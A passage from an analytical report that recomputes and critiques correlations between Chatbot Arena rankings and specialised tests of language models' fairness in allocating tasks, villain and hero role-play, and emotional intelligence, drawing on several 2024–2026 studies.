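| o3 | 1,444 | 21.69 | 18 | 0.433 | 52.07 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 1,442 | 17.97 | 20 | 0.415 | 44.26 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 1,430 | 26.83 | 7 | 0.491 | 58.67 |
| GPT-5 chat | 1,430 | 24.82 | 10 | 0.476 | 56.93 |
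| Qwen3 Max preview | 1,428 | 24.61 | 12 | 0.572 | 49.18 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,420 | 28.48 | 3 | 0.637 | 47.61 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1,420 | 24.72 | 11 | 0.547 | 46.28 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1,420 | 23.17 | 14 | 0.478 | 54.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 1,420 | 22.68 | 15 | 0.523 | 46.42 |
| Grok 4 | 1,420 | 22.20 | 16= | 0.619 | 34.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1,419 | 29.04 | 2 | 0.531 | 59.38 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,411 | 24.84 | 9 | 0.475 | 54.51 |
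| GPT-4.1 | 1,409 | 27.59 | 6 | 0.483 | 61.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,407 | 22.20 | 16= | 0.438 | 61.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,400 | 27.98 | 5 | 0.490 | 68.93 |
| o4-mini | 1,393 | 26.52 | 8 | 0.445 | 61.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 1,391 | 30.13 | 1 | 0.594 | 53.89 |
| Hunyuan TurboS | 1,383 | 28.06 | 4 | 0.446 | 69.46 |

Among the 20 models, those ranked higher on Arena tended to score lower on the SWF test. If models with tied scores share the average of their places, the squared differences between the two rankings add up to 2,158, and rho is 1 − (6 × 2,158)/(20 × 399), or −0.62. (An exact allowance for ties changes this by about 0.01.) The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.84 to −0.24. Shi and colleagues conclude that general conversational ability is a poor predictor of allocation skill. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) kept that conclusion in the version published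 in July 2026, writing that Arena ability "misaligns" with allocation skill. Neither description quite fits a correlation this far from zero, because Arena did predict the SWF score within this group, but in the wrong direction.

The Arena scores span only 72 points, so the first model would win about 60% of votes against the last. Much of the negative correlation comes from the top four models on Arena, three of which hold the last three places on the SWF list. Without those four, rho weakens to −0.39, and its interval includes zero. All 20 models tested in the mayor's role were strong ones in 2025, so the study can't show whether Arena would separate good allocators from very poor ones.

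When fairness and return are compared with Arena separately, rho is −0.09 for fairness (interval −0.52 to 0.38) and −0.61 for return, so the negative relation comes from efficiency. Shi and colleagues write that the top Arena models "prioritize efficiency but lead to severe inequality", but their own table shows those models to be less efficient. The four Arena leaders average a return of 48, while the bottom four average 63. The data don't support the conclusion that popular chatbots are less fair.

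The main table seems to list DeepSeek-V3.1's Gini coefficient as its fairness score by mistake. The appendix gives a Gini coefficient of 0.531 and a fairness score of 0.469. With the corrected score, rho for fairness is −0.05.

### Simple rules that beat the models

The researchers also ran four mechanical rules in the mayor's place.

| Rule for choosing a member | SWF score | Fairness | Return |
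|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest tasks so far (ties go to the highest return) | 36.46 | 0.959 | 38.90 |
| Among the few with the highest return so far | 31.24 | 0.250 | 122.19 |
| At random | 27.63 | 0.817 | 33.80 |
| Any of the six with the highest return so far | 17.01 | 0.534 | 34.25 |

Choosing at random did better than 15 of the 20 models. The rule that aims only at equality and the rule that aims only at return each did better than all 20.

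This result raises doubts about the measure as well as the models. Shi and colleagues multiplied fairness by return so that an allocator could not score well by pursuing one and ignoring the other. But the two one-sided rules came first and second, and the rule designed as a compromise scored below every model.

Multiplying fairness by return gives an extreme strategy a low score only if the neglected factor is close to zero, and here neither factor gets that low. Sharing the work almost equally still earned about a third of the highest return, because even the weaker members can solve some tasks using few resources. A model with a fairness of 0.5 would need a return of 73 to beat the equal-shares rule, which is more than any of the 20 models achieved.

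Mixing the two successful rules wouldn't help much either. Suppose a mayor used the equality rule for half the tasks and the efficiency rule for the other half, with the same success rate in both. Fairness would be about 0.60, and the return would be about 59, well below the midpoint of 81, because the equally shared half would account for most of the cost. The score would be roughly 36, slightly less than for equal shares alone. So a high SWF score isn't good evidence of the balanced judgement it was meant to measure.

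The compromise rule's result is also hard to explain. The rule picks only from the half of the team with the best records, yet its return is almost the same as that of random choice. Either a member's record is a poor guide when the rule spreads work over six members, or the run contains an error.

The models did have room to improve. The efficiency rule achieved a return of 122 using the running records that the mayors also saw. A random lottery has a fairness of 0.817 instead of 1, since chance alone gives some members more tasks than others. GPT-5 with high effort had about half the lottery's fairness, at 0.415, which is as unequal as sharing the work among five members. Its return of 44 was only about a third higher than the lottery's. Grok 4 stayed closer to the lottery's fairness, but its return of 35 was barely higher than the lottery's.

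Those records may have been faulty. In the one sample of feedback in the appendix, the task counts give a Gini coefficient of 0.22, but the figure shown to the mayor is 0.16. The same message lists a return of 11.73, although the total reward of 100 divided by the total cost of 17.05 is 5.9. If the real feedback contained such errors, the mayors were trying to balance two quantities with unreliable figures for both.

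### Who comes first depends on the averaging

Multiplying the fairness and return columns does not give the published scores. For Claude Sonnet 4, 0.490 × 68.93 is 33.8, which would put it first, ahead of DeepSeek-V3 with 32.0. The published scores are 27.98 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 30.13 for DeepSeek-V3. Shi and colleagues define the score for a single point in a run but do not state how they combined the 63 cases.

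A likely explanation is that the test multiplies fairness by return in each case and then averages the results. This gives a lower score than multiplying the two averages if a model is fair in some cases and efficient in others. Suppose a model has a fairness of 0.8 and a return of 20 in one case, and 0.2 and 80 in another. It scores 16 in both cases, so its average score is 16, but multiplying its average fairness of 0.5 by its average return of 50 gives 25. If so, Claude Sonnet 4 lost first place because it was rarely both fair and efficient in the same case.

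However, the appendix gives Claude Sonnet 4 a different score under the ordinary instructions, 30.22, which would put it first again. The two scores differ by 2.2 points, as much as first and fifth place do in the main table. The main table has no margins of error, and this discrepancy suggests that the order of the leading models means little. The correlation with Arena stays at about −0.63 with the higher score.

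### Profile bias

Shi and colleagues attribute the Arena leaders' poor results to how heavily they relied on the descriptions they were given of members before seeing them work. At the start of each case, the mayor receives a profile of every member's general ability. The correlation between these profiles and the number of tasks each member received was 0.55 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for the top-scoring DeepSeek-V3, but 0.80 for GPT-5 with high effort, 0.84 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.88 for Grok 4.

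The profiles were probably exam results, although one passage in the paper describes them as Arena ratings. Another passage gives MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, as an example of their source. The prompt in the appendix includes a table of members' results on five tests with answer keys, and an average, but no Arena ratings. So "profile bias" here means relying on exam results, and it isn't evidence that allocators go wrong when they trust a preference leaderboard.

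Across the 20 models, rho between reliance on profiles and SWF score is −0.83, the strongest relation in the study. According to the instructions, the mayor will get information about each member's cost, but the table has no cost column. A mayor who relies on the table will therefore pick members who answer correctly but may answer slowly, and slow answers lower the SWF score. In the sample feedback, the member with the second-best profile has a cost of 5.6, the highest on the team, while the member with the ninth-best profile has a cost of 0.8 and the only high return. Preferring the more accurate member is a mistake by the test's standards, but a real mayor who wanted a bridge inspected might reasonably do the same.

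Profile bias explains the link with Arena less well. Rho between a model's Arena score and its reliance on profiles is 0.35, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.69. GPT-4o was joint fifth on Arena in this group and relied on profiles least, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was sixteenth and relied on them almost as much as Grok 4. After controlling for reliance on profiles, the correlation between Arena and SWF scores is still about −0.6, so something else must account for most of it.

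Shi and colleagues add that the best allocators gave more weight to members' actual returns, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between tasks received and actual return was 0.76 for DeepSeek-V3, which ranked first, and 0.74 for GPT-5 with high effort, which ranked last. Kimi K2 ranked third with a correlation of only 0.44, mainly because it shared work more equally than any other model.

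Answer length may also help explain the negative correlation. The six models that wrote the most per round, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 with high effort, are all in the bottom seven on the SWF list. Most of them are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and several such models were near the top of Arena in 2025. This could produce a negative correlation even if being liked had no direct connection to being bad at allocation, but 20 models are too few to separate the two explanations.

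### Shorter reasoning and persuasion

Shi and colleagues tested the effect of length by telling nine of the models to explain their choices very briefly, or in a single short sentence. They report that fairness fell and return rose with shorter answers. They describe this as a shift towards utilitarianism, the view that the total benefit matters and not how it is divided.

The detailed figures support only the first half of this claim. Brief reasoning made the allocations more unequal, but it did not reliably make them more productive. (The appendix table has the wrong column headings, but its values match the Gini coefficients, returns and answer lengths given elsewhere.) With one-sentence explanations, inequality rose for eight of the nine models, and DeepSeek-V3's fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.42. Return rose for five models and fell for four. DeepSeek-V3's return barely changed (53.7 to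 54.9), while Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain, from 46.8 to 62.6, and Hunyuan TurboS dropped from 69.5 to 46.9.

The persuasion experiment added one or two sentences to the mayor's instructions. One version threatened the mayor with dismissal for being unfair, and another promised that fairness would strengthen the mayor's position. Two gentler versions appealed to justice as a principle and to the team's shared values. The researchers tried all four on the five best and five worst models.

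On average, the threat and the promise each raised fairness by 0.08 and lowered return by 6 or 7 points. The gentler appeals raised fairness by only 0.02 or 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4 reacted most strongly to the threat. Its fairness rose from 0.48 to 0.70, roughly the difference between sharing the work among six members and sharing it among eight, and its return fell from 72 to 53. DeepSeek-V3 reached the highest score of any model with any of the additions, 34.73, but this was still below the score of the rule that gives each task to whoever has had the fewest.

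If a sentence about dismissal can change a model's allocations this much, its allocations under the original instructions are poor evidence of a fixed preference. As with SAGE, different instructions might also change the ranking and therefore its correlation with Arena.

### Preference or lack of skill

Another problem with the claim that models are utilitarian by default is that none of the 20 came close to the return of the simple efficiency rule, though all were less fair than a lottery. A model that concentrates work on a few members and still produces little may be trying to maximise output and failing, or trying to balance output with fairness and doing it badly. The SWF score is the same in either case, because it combines a model's goal with how well the model achieves it.

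*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) measures how a model balances equality against efficiency separately from how competently it pursues either goal. In the test, the model assigns tasks of different sizes to four workers over 30 periods, and equal pay costs the company about 30% of its highest possible revenue. One score places the model's choices between pure equality and pure efficiency. A competency score comes from separate runs in which the model has only one goal, either to maximise revenue or to pay workers equally. A reliability score reflects how much the model's choices vary between runs.

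Fifteen of the 16 models had competency scores of at least 0.90, so Fish and colleagues could treat most of the choices as deliberate. Some capable models were less reliable. Each run of Claude Opus 4.1 leaned either clearly towards equality or strongly towards efficiency, and an average would have hidden this split. Some averages in the Tencent table may hide similar splits.

Other studies disagree about the default. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the Tencent result. It found that models dividing indivisible goods tended to maximise total value unless told to be fair, and that they tolerated large inequalities. By contrast, Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025), at the US Federal Reserve and Stanford, found that most models favoured equal splits in dictator games, where one player decides how to divide a sum. The models' estimated dislike of inequality was greater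 than is typical of people in such experiments. Framing also changed those preferences. How utilitarian a model looks seems to depend heavily on whether it is splitting a sum of money or managing a workforce.

### What equal task counts leave out

Fairness in the Tencent test means everyone gets the same number of tasks, but theories of fair division usually start from what each person wants. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses three standard definitions. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would prefer another person's share to their own. It is proportional if each of n people gets at least 1/n of the total value, as that person values it. A person's maximin share is the most they could guarantee themselves by dividing the goods into n piles and taking the worst one.

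In one of their examples, you are one of four pirates dividing a treasure that you value at $236, and you receive a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to you. Your share is proportional because it is worth at least a quarter of the total, or $59. You might still envy a pirate whose pile you value at $90.

If every task pays the same commission and members want only commissions, giving each member the same number of tasks satisfies all three definitions. But in *EconEvals*, pay depends on the size of a task, so workers who do the same number of tasks can earn very different amounts. Equal counts also don't account for need, such as when one worker has children to feed and another has savings. They leave out merit, effort, and whether someone would prefer fewer tasks. They also leave out the people waiting for the work, who are worse off when a task goes to a member likely to fail. Han and colleagues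 acknowledge that their definitions omit need and merit. No person gained or lost anything in the Tencent simulation, because all 12 recipients were language models.

Shi and colleagues also did not ask people which allocations they would consider fair, but Han and colleagues did. They used answers from 150 people who had judged whether their own share of a treasure was acceptable or whether they would swap it for someone else's. Each model answered the same questions in the same order. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the matching person least often, at 55%, and Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, agreed most often, at 67%. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in the comparison, agreed 61% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60%. People often disagreed with one another, so no model could have come close to 100%.

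The models drew a sharper line than people did between envy-free allocations and those that met only a weaker standard. They almost never accepted a swap that would help another pirate at their own expense, while some people did. Larger models and those with stronger reasoning were not consistently closer to human judgement. This fits the idea that general ability and fairness judgements are separate, although it isn't a comparison with Arena.

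The same may be true of moral reasoning more broadly. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether a research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. A model judge checks which criteria a model's reasoning meets. Neither the usual scaling laws, by which larger models do better, nor results on existing tests of mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning predicted a model's score. Those tests measure something different from Arena, so we can't tell from this result whether Arena would predict moral reasoning any better.

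The marking scheme may be partly responsible for this result. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalysed *MoReBench* and found that the models' low scores depended partly on how the experts worded the criteria and which considerations they included. A model could lose marks for a sound argument that the experts had not listed. Such noise would weaken any correlation with other tests.

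## Role-play: portraying villains

A writer or game designer who uses a language model to play a villain needs it to lie, scheme and bully convincingly. Companies train their models to be helpful and honest, so a model that people like in ordinary chat might play a villain badly. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Too Good to be Bad*. Their scores show almost no relation between how well models do on Arena and how well they play villains. They attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful behaviour. But the same scores show that Arena was hardly a better guide to how well models play good characters, which safety training doesn't obviously explain.

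### How the Moral RolePlay test works

The test, called Moral RolePlay, uses scenes from *CoSER* (2025), a collection of dialogue extracted from well-known novels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled each character with personality traits and one of four moral levels. Level 1 is for moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, and Level 2 is for well-meaning but flawed characters. Level 3 is for egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm, and Level 4 is for villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel boy king of *Game of Thrones*. Villains made up only 2.6% of the collection's 54,591 portrayals, so the researchers drew a balanced set of 800 characters, 200 from each level.

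The model under test reads that it is an expert actor, followed by the character's profile and the scene, and then plays the part. Model judges look for places where the character's words, actions or thoughts don't fit the listed traits, and rate the severity of each lapse from 1 to 5. The character's score is

S = 5 + 0.15 × T − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × Dm

Here T is the number of turns in which the character speaks, D is the total severity of all the lapses, and Dm is the severity of the worst one. The bonus for turns compensates for the greater chance of lapses in a longer part.

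Suppose a character speaks six times and has two lapses, with severities of 2 and 3. D is 5 and Dm is 3, so the score is 5 + 0.9 − 2.5 − 0.3, or 3.1. If the worse lapse were a 4, the score would be 2.5. A difference of 0.6 between two models therefore equals about one point of severity per character. Scores can exceed 5, and a character who speaks ten times without a lapse scores 6.5.

The formula is close to the one in *CoSER*, which starts from 100, subtracts 5 for each point of severity and adds 1.5 for each turn. Yi and colleagues in effect divided those numbers by ten, lowered the starting score and added the extra penalty for the worst lapse.

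The paper's case study seems at first not to fit this formula. Two models each wrote a scene between Maeve, a manipulative fairy queen, and Erawan, a paranoid king whose tower she wants to enter. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote a tense battle of wits and lost 8 points. Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking lost 16 points for a shouting match in which Maeve gave away valuable information and Erawan shoved her. If D were 16, the score would be −3.5 before the bonus for turns, far below any average in the study.

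The deductions of 8 and 16 points are totals for two characters, whereas the formula scores each character separately. GLM-4.6 lost 4 points on each character. Claude lost 8 on each, including 5 for its worst lapse as Maeve and 4 for its worst as Erawan. If each character spoke eight times, GLM-4.6 would score 3.8 for both, and Claude would score 1.7 for Maeve and 1.8 for Erawan. These scores are plausible, since the judges called GLM-4.6's portrayal strong and Claude's poor.

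### Scores fall as characters get worse

The 18 models scored an average of 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Every model scored lower on villains than on paragons, by 0.31 to 0.85, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Under the formula, the average drop equals about one extra point of severity per character.

Most of the drop in scores comes between flawed characters and egoists. Scores fall only 0.09 from egoists to villains, and four models, including GLM-4.6 and OpenAI's o3, scored slightly higher on villains than on egoists. Yi and colleagues conclude that self-serving behaviour is the main obstacle. If malice were the main obstacle, we'd expect a larger drop from egoists to villains.

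### The villain ranking and its correlation with Arena

The table lists the 18 models in Arena order, ranked only against each other. In the peer-reviewed version of *Too Good to be Bad*, published in July 2026, Yi, Jiang and colleagues kept their scores and their conclusion that Arena is a poor predictor.

| Model | Arena score | Arena place | Paragon score | Paragon place | Villain score | Villain place |
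|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,451 | 1 | 3.42 | 1 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 1,447 | 2 | 3.20 | 10= | 2.53 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 1,445 | 3 | 3.35 | 4 | 2.54 | 12= |
| o3 | 1,440 | 4= | 3.16 | 15 | 2.70 | 6 |
| ChatGPT-4o, latest | 1,440 | 4= | 3.31 | 6 | 2.65 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,438 | 6 | 3.20 | 10= | 2.56 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1,437 | 7 | 3.23 | 9 | 2.48 | 16 |
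| Qwen3 Max | 1,423 | 8 | 2.83 | 18 | 2.33 | 18 |
| GLM-4.6 | 1,422 | 9 | 3.41 | 2 | 2.96 | 1 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1,420 | 10 | 3.25 | 8 | 2.50 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,417 | 11 | 3.17 | 13= | 2.62 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1,416 | 12 | 3.32 | 5 | 2.71 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 1,415 | 13= | 3.37 | 3 | 2.82 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,415 | 13= | 3.10 | 16 | 2.79 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 1,413 | 15 | 2.87 | 17 | 2.54 | 12= |
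| GLM-4.5 | 1,406 | 16 | 3.17 | 13= | 2.55 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,391 | 17 | 3.26 | 7 | 2.41 | 17 |
| Hunyuan TurboS | 1,380 | 18 | 3.18 | 12 | 2.66 | 7 |

When tied models are given the average of their places, the squared differences between the Arena and villain rankings add up to 991.5. Rho is then 1 − (6 × 991.5)/(18 × 323), or −0.02, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 0.46. Within this group, a model's place on Arena did not predict how well it played a villain, although a moderate relation in either direction remains possible.

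For moral paragons, rho is 0.30, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.68. It is 0.07 for flawed but good characters and 0.12 for egoists. These values are too uncertain to rank, but Arena predicted role-play about as poorly for flawed but good characters as for villains, which doesn't suggest that its weakness is limited to villains.

The group includes two Claude models, each tested with and without thinking. All four entries are in Arena's top seven, but none ranks above tenth on villains. Without them, rho rises to 0.19 for villains and falls to 0.22 for paragons. So almost all of the difference in how well Arena predicts paragon and villain scores comes from one company's models.

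Range restriction probably explains part of the weak relation, since only 71 Arena points separate the first model from the last, almost the same span as in the fairness test. Yi and colleagues point out that GLM-4.6 ranked first on villains and only tenth on Arena. But its Arena score is close enough to the leader's that, by the formula, it could expect 46% of votes in a match between them.

A comparison that included weak models would probably show a clearer relation between Arena scores and role-play performance. *CoSER* ran a role-play test, scored out of 100, on models from GPT-4o down to small open ones. GPT-4o came first with 60, while Vicuna 13B, which is near the bottom of Arena today, scored 48 and Qwen2 7B scored 46. *CoSER* doesn't list Arena scores, but differences in ability this large usually appear on Arena too.

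Choosing the Arena leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have worked fairly well, since it ranked first at playing paragons and fourth at playing villains. But it had also assigned the characters' traits and moral levels, which gives it an advantage over the other models if it interprets a character the same way when labelling the profile and playing the part.

### How reliable the villain scores are

Villain scores range only from 2.33 to 2.96, a difference equal to about one point of severity per character. The ten models in seventh to sixteenth place are within 0.18 of one another. Yi and colleagues report no margins of error, but they repeated the test on 12 models with differently worded instructions, which gives a rough idea of how much the scores vary.

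The standard prompt describes the model as playing the role of a character, while the other version describes it as the character. The average villain score barely changed, from 2.60 to 2.61, but individual models' scores moved by 0.09 on average, and Qwen3 Max's fell by 0.26. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 2.48 to 2.63, which would have put it ninth in the main ranking instead of sixteenth. Its low place in that ranking is one of the paper's main pieces of evidence that safety training hurts villain role-play.

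Even so, noise of this kind can't explain the lack of correlation with Arena. The villain scores from the two wordings have an ordinary correlation of 0.83, and at that reliability a true correlation of 0.60 with Arena would still appear as about 0.55. For these 12 models, rho with Arena is about 0.05 with one wording and 0.06 with the other. However, both versions used the same characters and judging method, so any judging bias would affect both.

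Human readers need to check the judging, but Yi and colleagues don't report such a check. The judging method comes from *CoSER*, where model judges agreed with people about which model did better 65% to 78% of the time, depending on the judge.

The effect of thinking is also uncertain. Yi and colleagues write that it slightly hinders villain portrayals, based on seven models they tested with and without it. The average score was 2.57 with thinking and 2.59 without; four models did worse with it and three did better. Qwen3 Max came last with thinking turned on, but without it the model scored 2.48, level with Claude Opus 4.1.

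### The case for blaming safety training

Yi and colleagues argue that safety training suppresses the behaviour a model needs to play a villain. The consistent fall in scores fits this idea, as does the shouting match between Maeve and Erawan, in which Claude replaced scheming with open aggression. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than ordinary hostility, which would make an angry villain easier to write than a cunning one.

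Claude's results offer some further support. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a reputation for strong safety training, and the four Claude models' scores fell by an average of 0.72 between paragons and villains, compared with 0.56 for the other 14 models. But DeepSeek-V3's score fell the most, by 0.85, and Yi and colleagues don't measure how much safety training any model received. Claude Opus 4.1 was also only average at playing paragons, so its difficulty with villains doesn't fully explain its mismatch with Arena.

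The researchers also calculated an average penalty for each personality trait. Negative traits averaged 3.41, neutral ones 3.23 and positive ones 3.16. The paper doesn't define the unit, so the size of these differences is hard to judge. The differences also partly repeat the main result, because most characters with negative traits are egoists and villains, the groups that scored lower.

Yi and colleagues list hypocritical, deceitful and selfish villains as having the highest penalties among villains, at 3.52 to 3.55. They attribute this to the conflict between these traits and the honesty and helpfulness that models learn in training. But in their figures for common traits, villains described as loyal had a higher penalty, at 3.74. Loyal paragons, at 3.43, also had a higher penalty than cruel villains, at 3.33. Models aren't trained to avoid loyalty, so some traits must be hard to portray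 for other reasons. Portraying loyalty may depend on knowing whom the character is loyal to, and a judge can easily spot a betrayal.

Individual villains varied far more than these averages. The highest penalty, 3.88, was for John Beecham, the violent and paranoid killer in *The Alienist*. The penalty was only 1.29 for Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive bully in *Trainspotting*, and 0.28 for Monsieur Bamatabois, a cruel and arrogant minor character in *Les Misérables*. Models can evidently portray cruelty when the part is simple. This pattern fits the researchers' distinction between cunning and plain aggression, but it would also appear if complicated characters were simply harder to play.

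Separating these explanations would require testing the same model with and without safety training. Yi and colleagues compared different companies' finished models, which also differ in size, training data and style.

### One model before and after preference training

In a later study, *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) wrote profiles for 211 characters, about half of them immoral. Some characters came from films and television, and others were invented. Five open models played them in scenes with three characters each, and GPT-4o scored the results on three of the four *CoSER* measures. All five models scored 6 to 9 points lower, out of 100, in scenes where at least two of the characters were immoral.

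A character's fame made little consistent difference, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain why villains are harder to portray. Writing the profile as a structured list or as a continuous description also made little difference.

Jun and colleagues then compared two versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model. The earlier version had learned from examples how to follow instructions. The later one was also trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, to make the model more likely to write answers like the preferred one. The table shows the scores for character fidelity, which is how closely the portrayal matches the profile, and the average of all three measures.

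| Version | Fidelity, moral | Fidelity, immoral | Average, moral | Average, immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 15.88 | 13.44 | 19.70 | 15.37 |
| After preference training | 16.67 | 7.01 | 25.42 | 17.79 |

Preference training roughly halved fidelity in the immoral scenes and slightly raised it in the moral ones. This is the best evidence for Yi and colleagues' explanation, because it compares the same model with and without preference training. It also matters for Arena, whose votes are preferences between pairs of answers, because training a model to write the answer people prefer can make it less faithful to an immoral character.

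But average scores rose in both moral and immoral scenes, because the later version's characters seemed more human and its stories were better. A reader who cared more about entertainment than strict accuracy might prefer the later version's villains. The gap between moral and immoral scenes averaged 4.3 points before the preference training and 7.6 afterwards, so more than half of it already existed. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that immoral profiles contain more conflict and manipulation, which may be harder to write whatever the training.

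The comparison involves one model, and preference training rewards clear and useful answers as well as harmless ones. The result therefore can't show whether rewarding clarity, usefulness or harmlessness weakened the model's portrayal of villains. An experiment that removed only the safety examples would test the effect of safety training more directly.

Jun and colleagues also rewrote profiles to change the same character's morality. Making moral characters immoral lowered the scores of the two models they tested by 20 and 22 points, while the opposite change raised them by only 2 and 3. This supports the view that the moral content matters more than who the character is. However, the ordinary gap between moral and immoral scenes was only 8 or 9 points for these models, so the rewriting itself may have caused part of the drop, perhaps by making the profiles inconsistent. Changing a single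 field, such as the character's goals or morality, had about half the effect.

Specialised training can also have the opposite effect. *CoSER* trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on dialogue from novels, and human readers rated its role-play 6.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.0 for GPT-4o. Tencent's training with simulated users had a similar effect on a small model's emotional support.

### RP-Bench: votes on single replies and on whole dialogues

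Model judges gave all the villain scores, and people who enjoy role-play may value different things. *RP-Bench*, a community benchmark published under the name LeviTheWeasel, collected 2,013 votes from 338 people and compared them with model judges' scores. It covers role-play in general and doesn't include Arena scores.

Most of the votes were on single replies. After removing suspicious votes, the benchmark's developer ranked the models with a Bradley-Terry model, as Arena does. The ranking's correlations with the judges' scores were between about −0.3 and 0. The developer concluded that voters respond to something the judges can't measure.

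The votes are too few to establish this. Only 11 of the 20 models have a rating for single replies, and those ratings are within 62 points of one another, while a typical confidence interval is about 260 points wide. With ratings this uncertain, even a judge with exactly the voters' taste could show a correlation near zero. For the judges' overall score, rho is −0.14, with an interval from −0.70 to 0.51. The page also lists Claude Opus among the models that do worse with voters, although it gives no single-reply rating for either version of Opus tested.

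A smaller set of 434 votes covered complete dialogues of 12 turns, and here voters and judges agreed moderately (rho = 0.50 across all 20 models, interval 0.05 to 0.77). Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 took the first two places. Ratings of complete dialogues had a correlation of −0.13 with ratings of single replies, so people may prefer different models after a longer scene than after a first reply. If this holds up with more votes, it would be a reason to doubt Arena's ranking for role-play, because most Arena conversations last only one or two turns.

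*RP-Bench* has other weaknesses as a source. Its developer based the criteria on about 12 chats by about five role-players, and warns that the results reflect the participants' taste. When a model compared 168 pairs of replies twice, with the order swapped the second time, it changed its answer for 64% of them. The developer recommends testing every pair in both orders.

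## Social situations judged by human voters

When a specialised test disagrees with Arena, the difference may come from the questions, the judges, or how the test turns judgements into scores. SAGE and the villain test differed from Arena in all three, and language models did most of their judging. Two other studies kept Arena's basic method, in which people choose between two anonymous answers, but changed the questions and the voters.

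### Paid readers and personal dilemmas

In *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024), 20 language models wrote a test of emotional intelligence, took it, and graded one another's answers. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their ranking is of no use to a buyer today, but the study is still evidence about the method.

The test began with one-sentence scenarios from an existing collection, such as a boy who blames himself for his football team's defeat. Each model expanded five of them into first-person accounts of 250 to 350 words, for a total of 100 dilemmas. In one, a doctoral student's mother accuses the student of neglecting the family and hangs up. Every model then replied to every dilemma. To keep models from winning just by writing more, the instructions suggested a limit of 250 words, and the researchers cut off longer replies at the end of a sentence.

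To check the models' grades against human judgement, Zhao and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay participants. After attention checks, 102 people remained, most of them from the UK. They read a dilemma and two replies, then chose one reply as slightly or much better, with no option for a tie. To limit costs, the study included only nine of the 20 models in this comparison, and participants gave 1,343 ratings.

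The correlation between Arena's ranking and the human voters' ranking on social situations was 0.48. With only nine models, the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.29 to 0.87, so the true correlation could be anywhere from weakly negative to very strongly positive. The ranking by the council of 20 models matched the human ranking much more closely, with a correlation of 0.92 and an interval from 0.64 to 0.98.

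But the council had a large advantage over Arena, because it graded replies to the same dilemmas that the participants read, while Arena's scores came from other people's questions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the close match may be mainly due to their narrow task. The two intervals also overlap, so nine models are too few to establish how much better the council is.

Two participants rating the same pair of replies agreed only 51.9% of the time. If agreement means choosing the same side, as the paper defines it for the model judges, a coin toss would give 50%. Readers who split 60 to 40 over each pair would agree about 52% of the time, since 0.6² + 0.4² is 0.52. A ranking can still be reliable when votes are this divided, because random disagreements largely cancel out over many votes. The council's 0.92 correlation with the human ranking suggests that this happened, since a ranking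 that was mostly noise would be unlikely to match another so well. Noise in the participants' votes is therefore unlikely to be the main reason Arena's correlation was lower.

### Emotional requests taken from Arena

Many people use Arena for code, homework or trivia, so a ranking based only on its emotional requests might match the participants' views more closely. Arena had released about 33,000 user requests. Zhao and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to find those that would help assess emotional intelligence, and it flagged 2,680 (8%). One user asked why they had not been invited to a parent's wedding, another wanted a joke to cheer them up, and a third wanted an email telling a professor that they would not be joining a doctoral programme.

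The released data had no answers from the nine models, so the researchers generated new ones for 100 of the requests. GPT-4o mini, a cheaper version of GPT-4o, compared each model's answers with those of Qwen1.5 32B, with each pair shown in both orders. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.52 with the human ranking, compared with 0.48 for Arena's general ranking.

That gain is tiny. Assuming no ties, the sum of squared differences between the two rankings fell from 62 to 58, and swapping two neighbouring models can change it by that much. Such a small gain suggests that choosing requests on the right broad subject isn't enough to reproduce the participants' ranking. A request for a joke is quite different from a 300-word description of a family quarrel. A multiple-choice test of emotional intelligence also had a much lower correlation than the council's.

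However, the experiment changed the judge as well as the requests. GPT-4o mini, rather than Arena visitors, judged the new answers, so 0.52 measures how well its preferences on emotional requests match the participants' ranking. Arena's voters might have agreed with the participants more closely on those requests, or less closely.

### How the word limit affected the ranking

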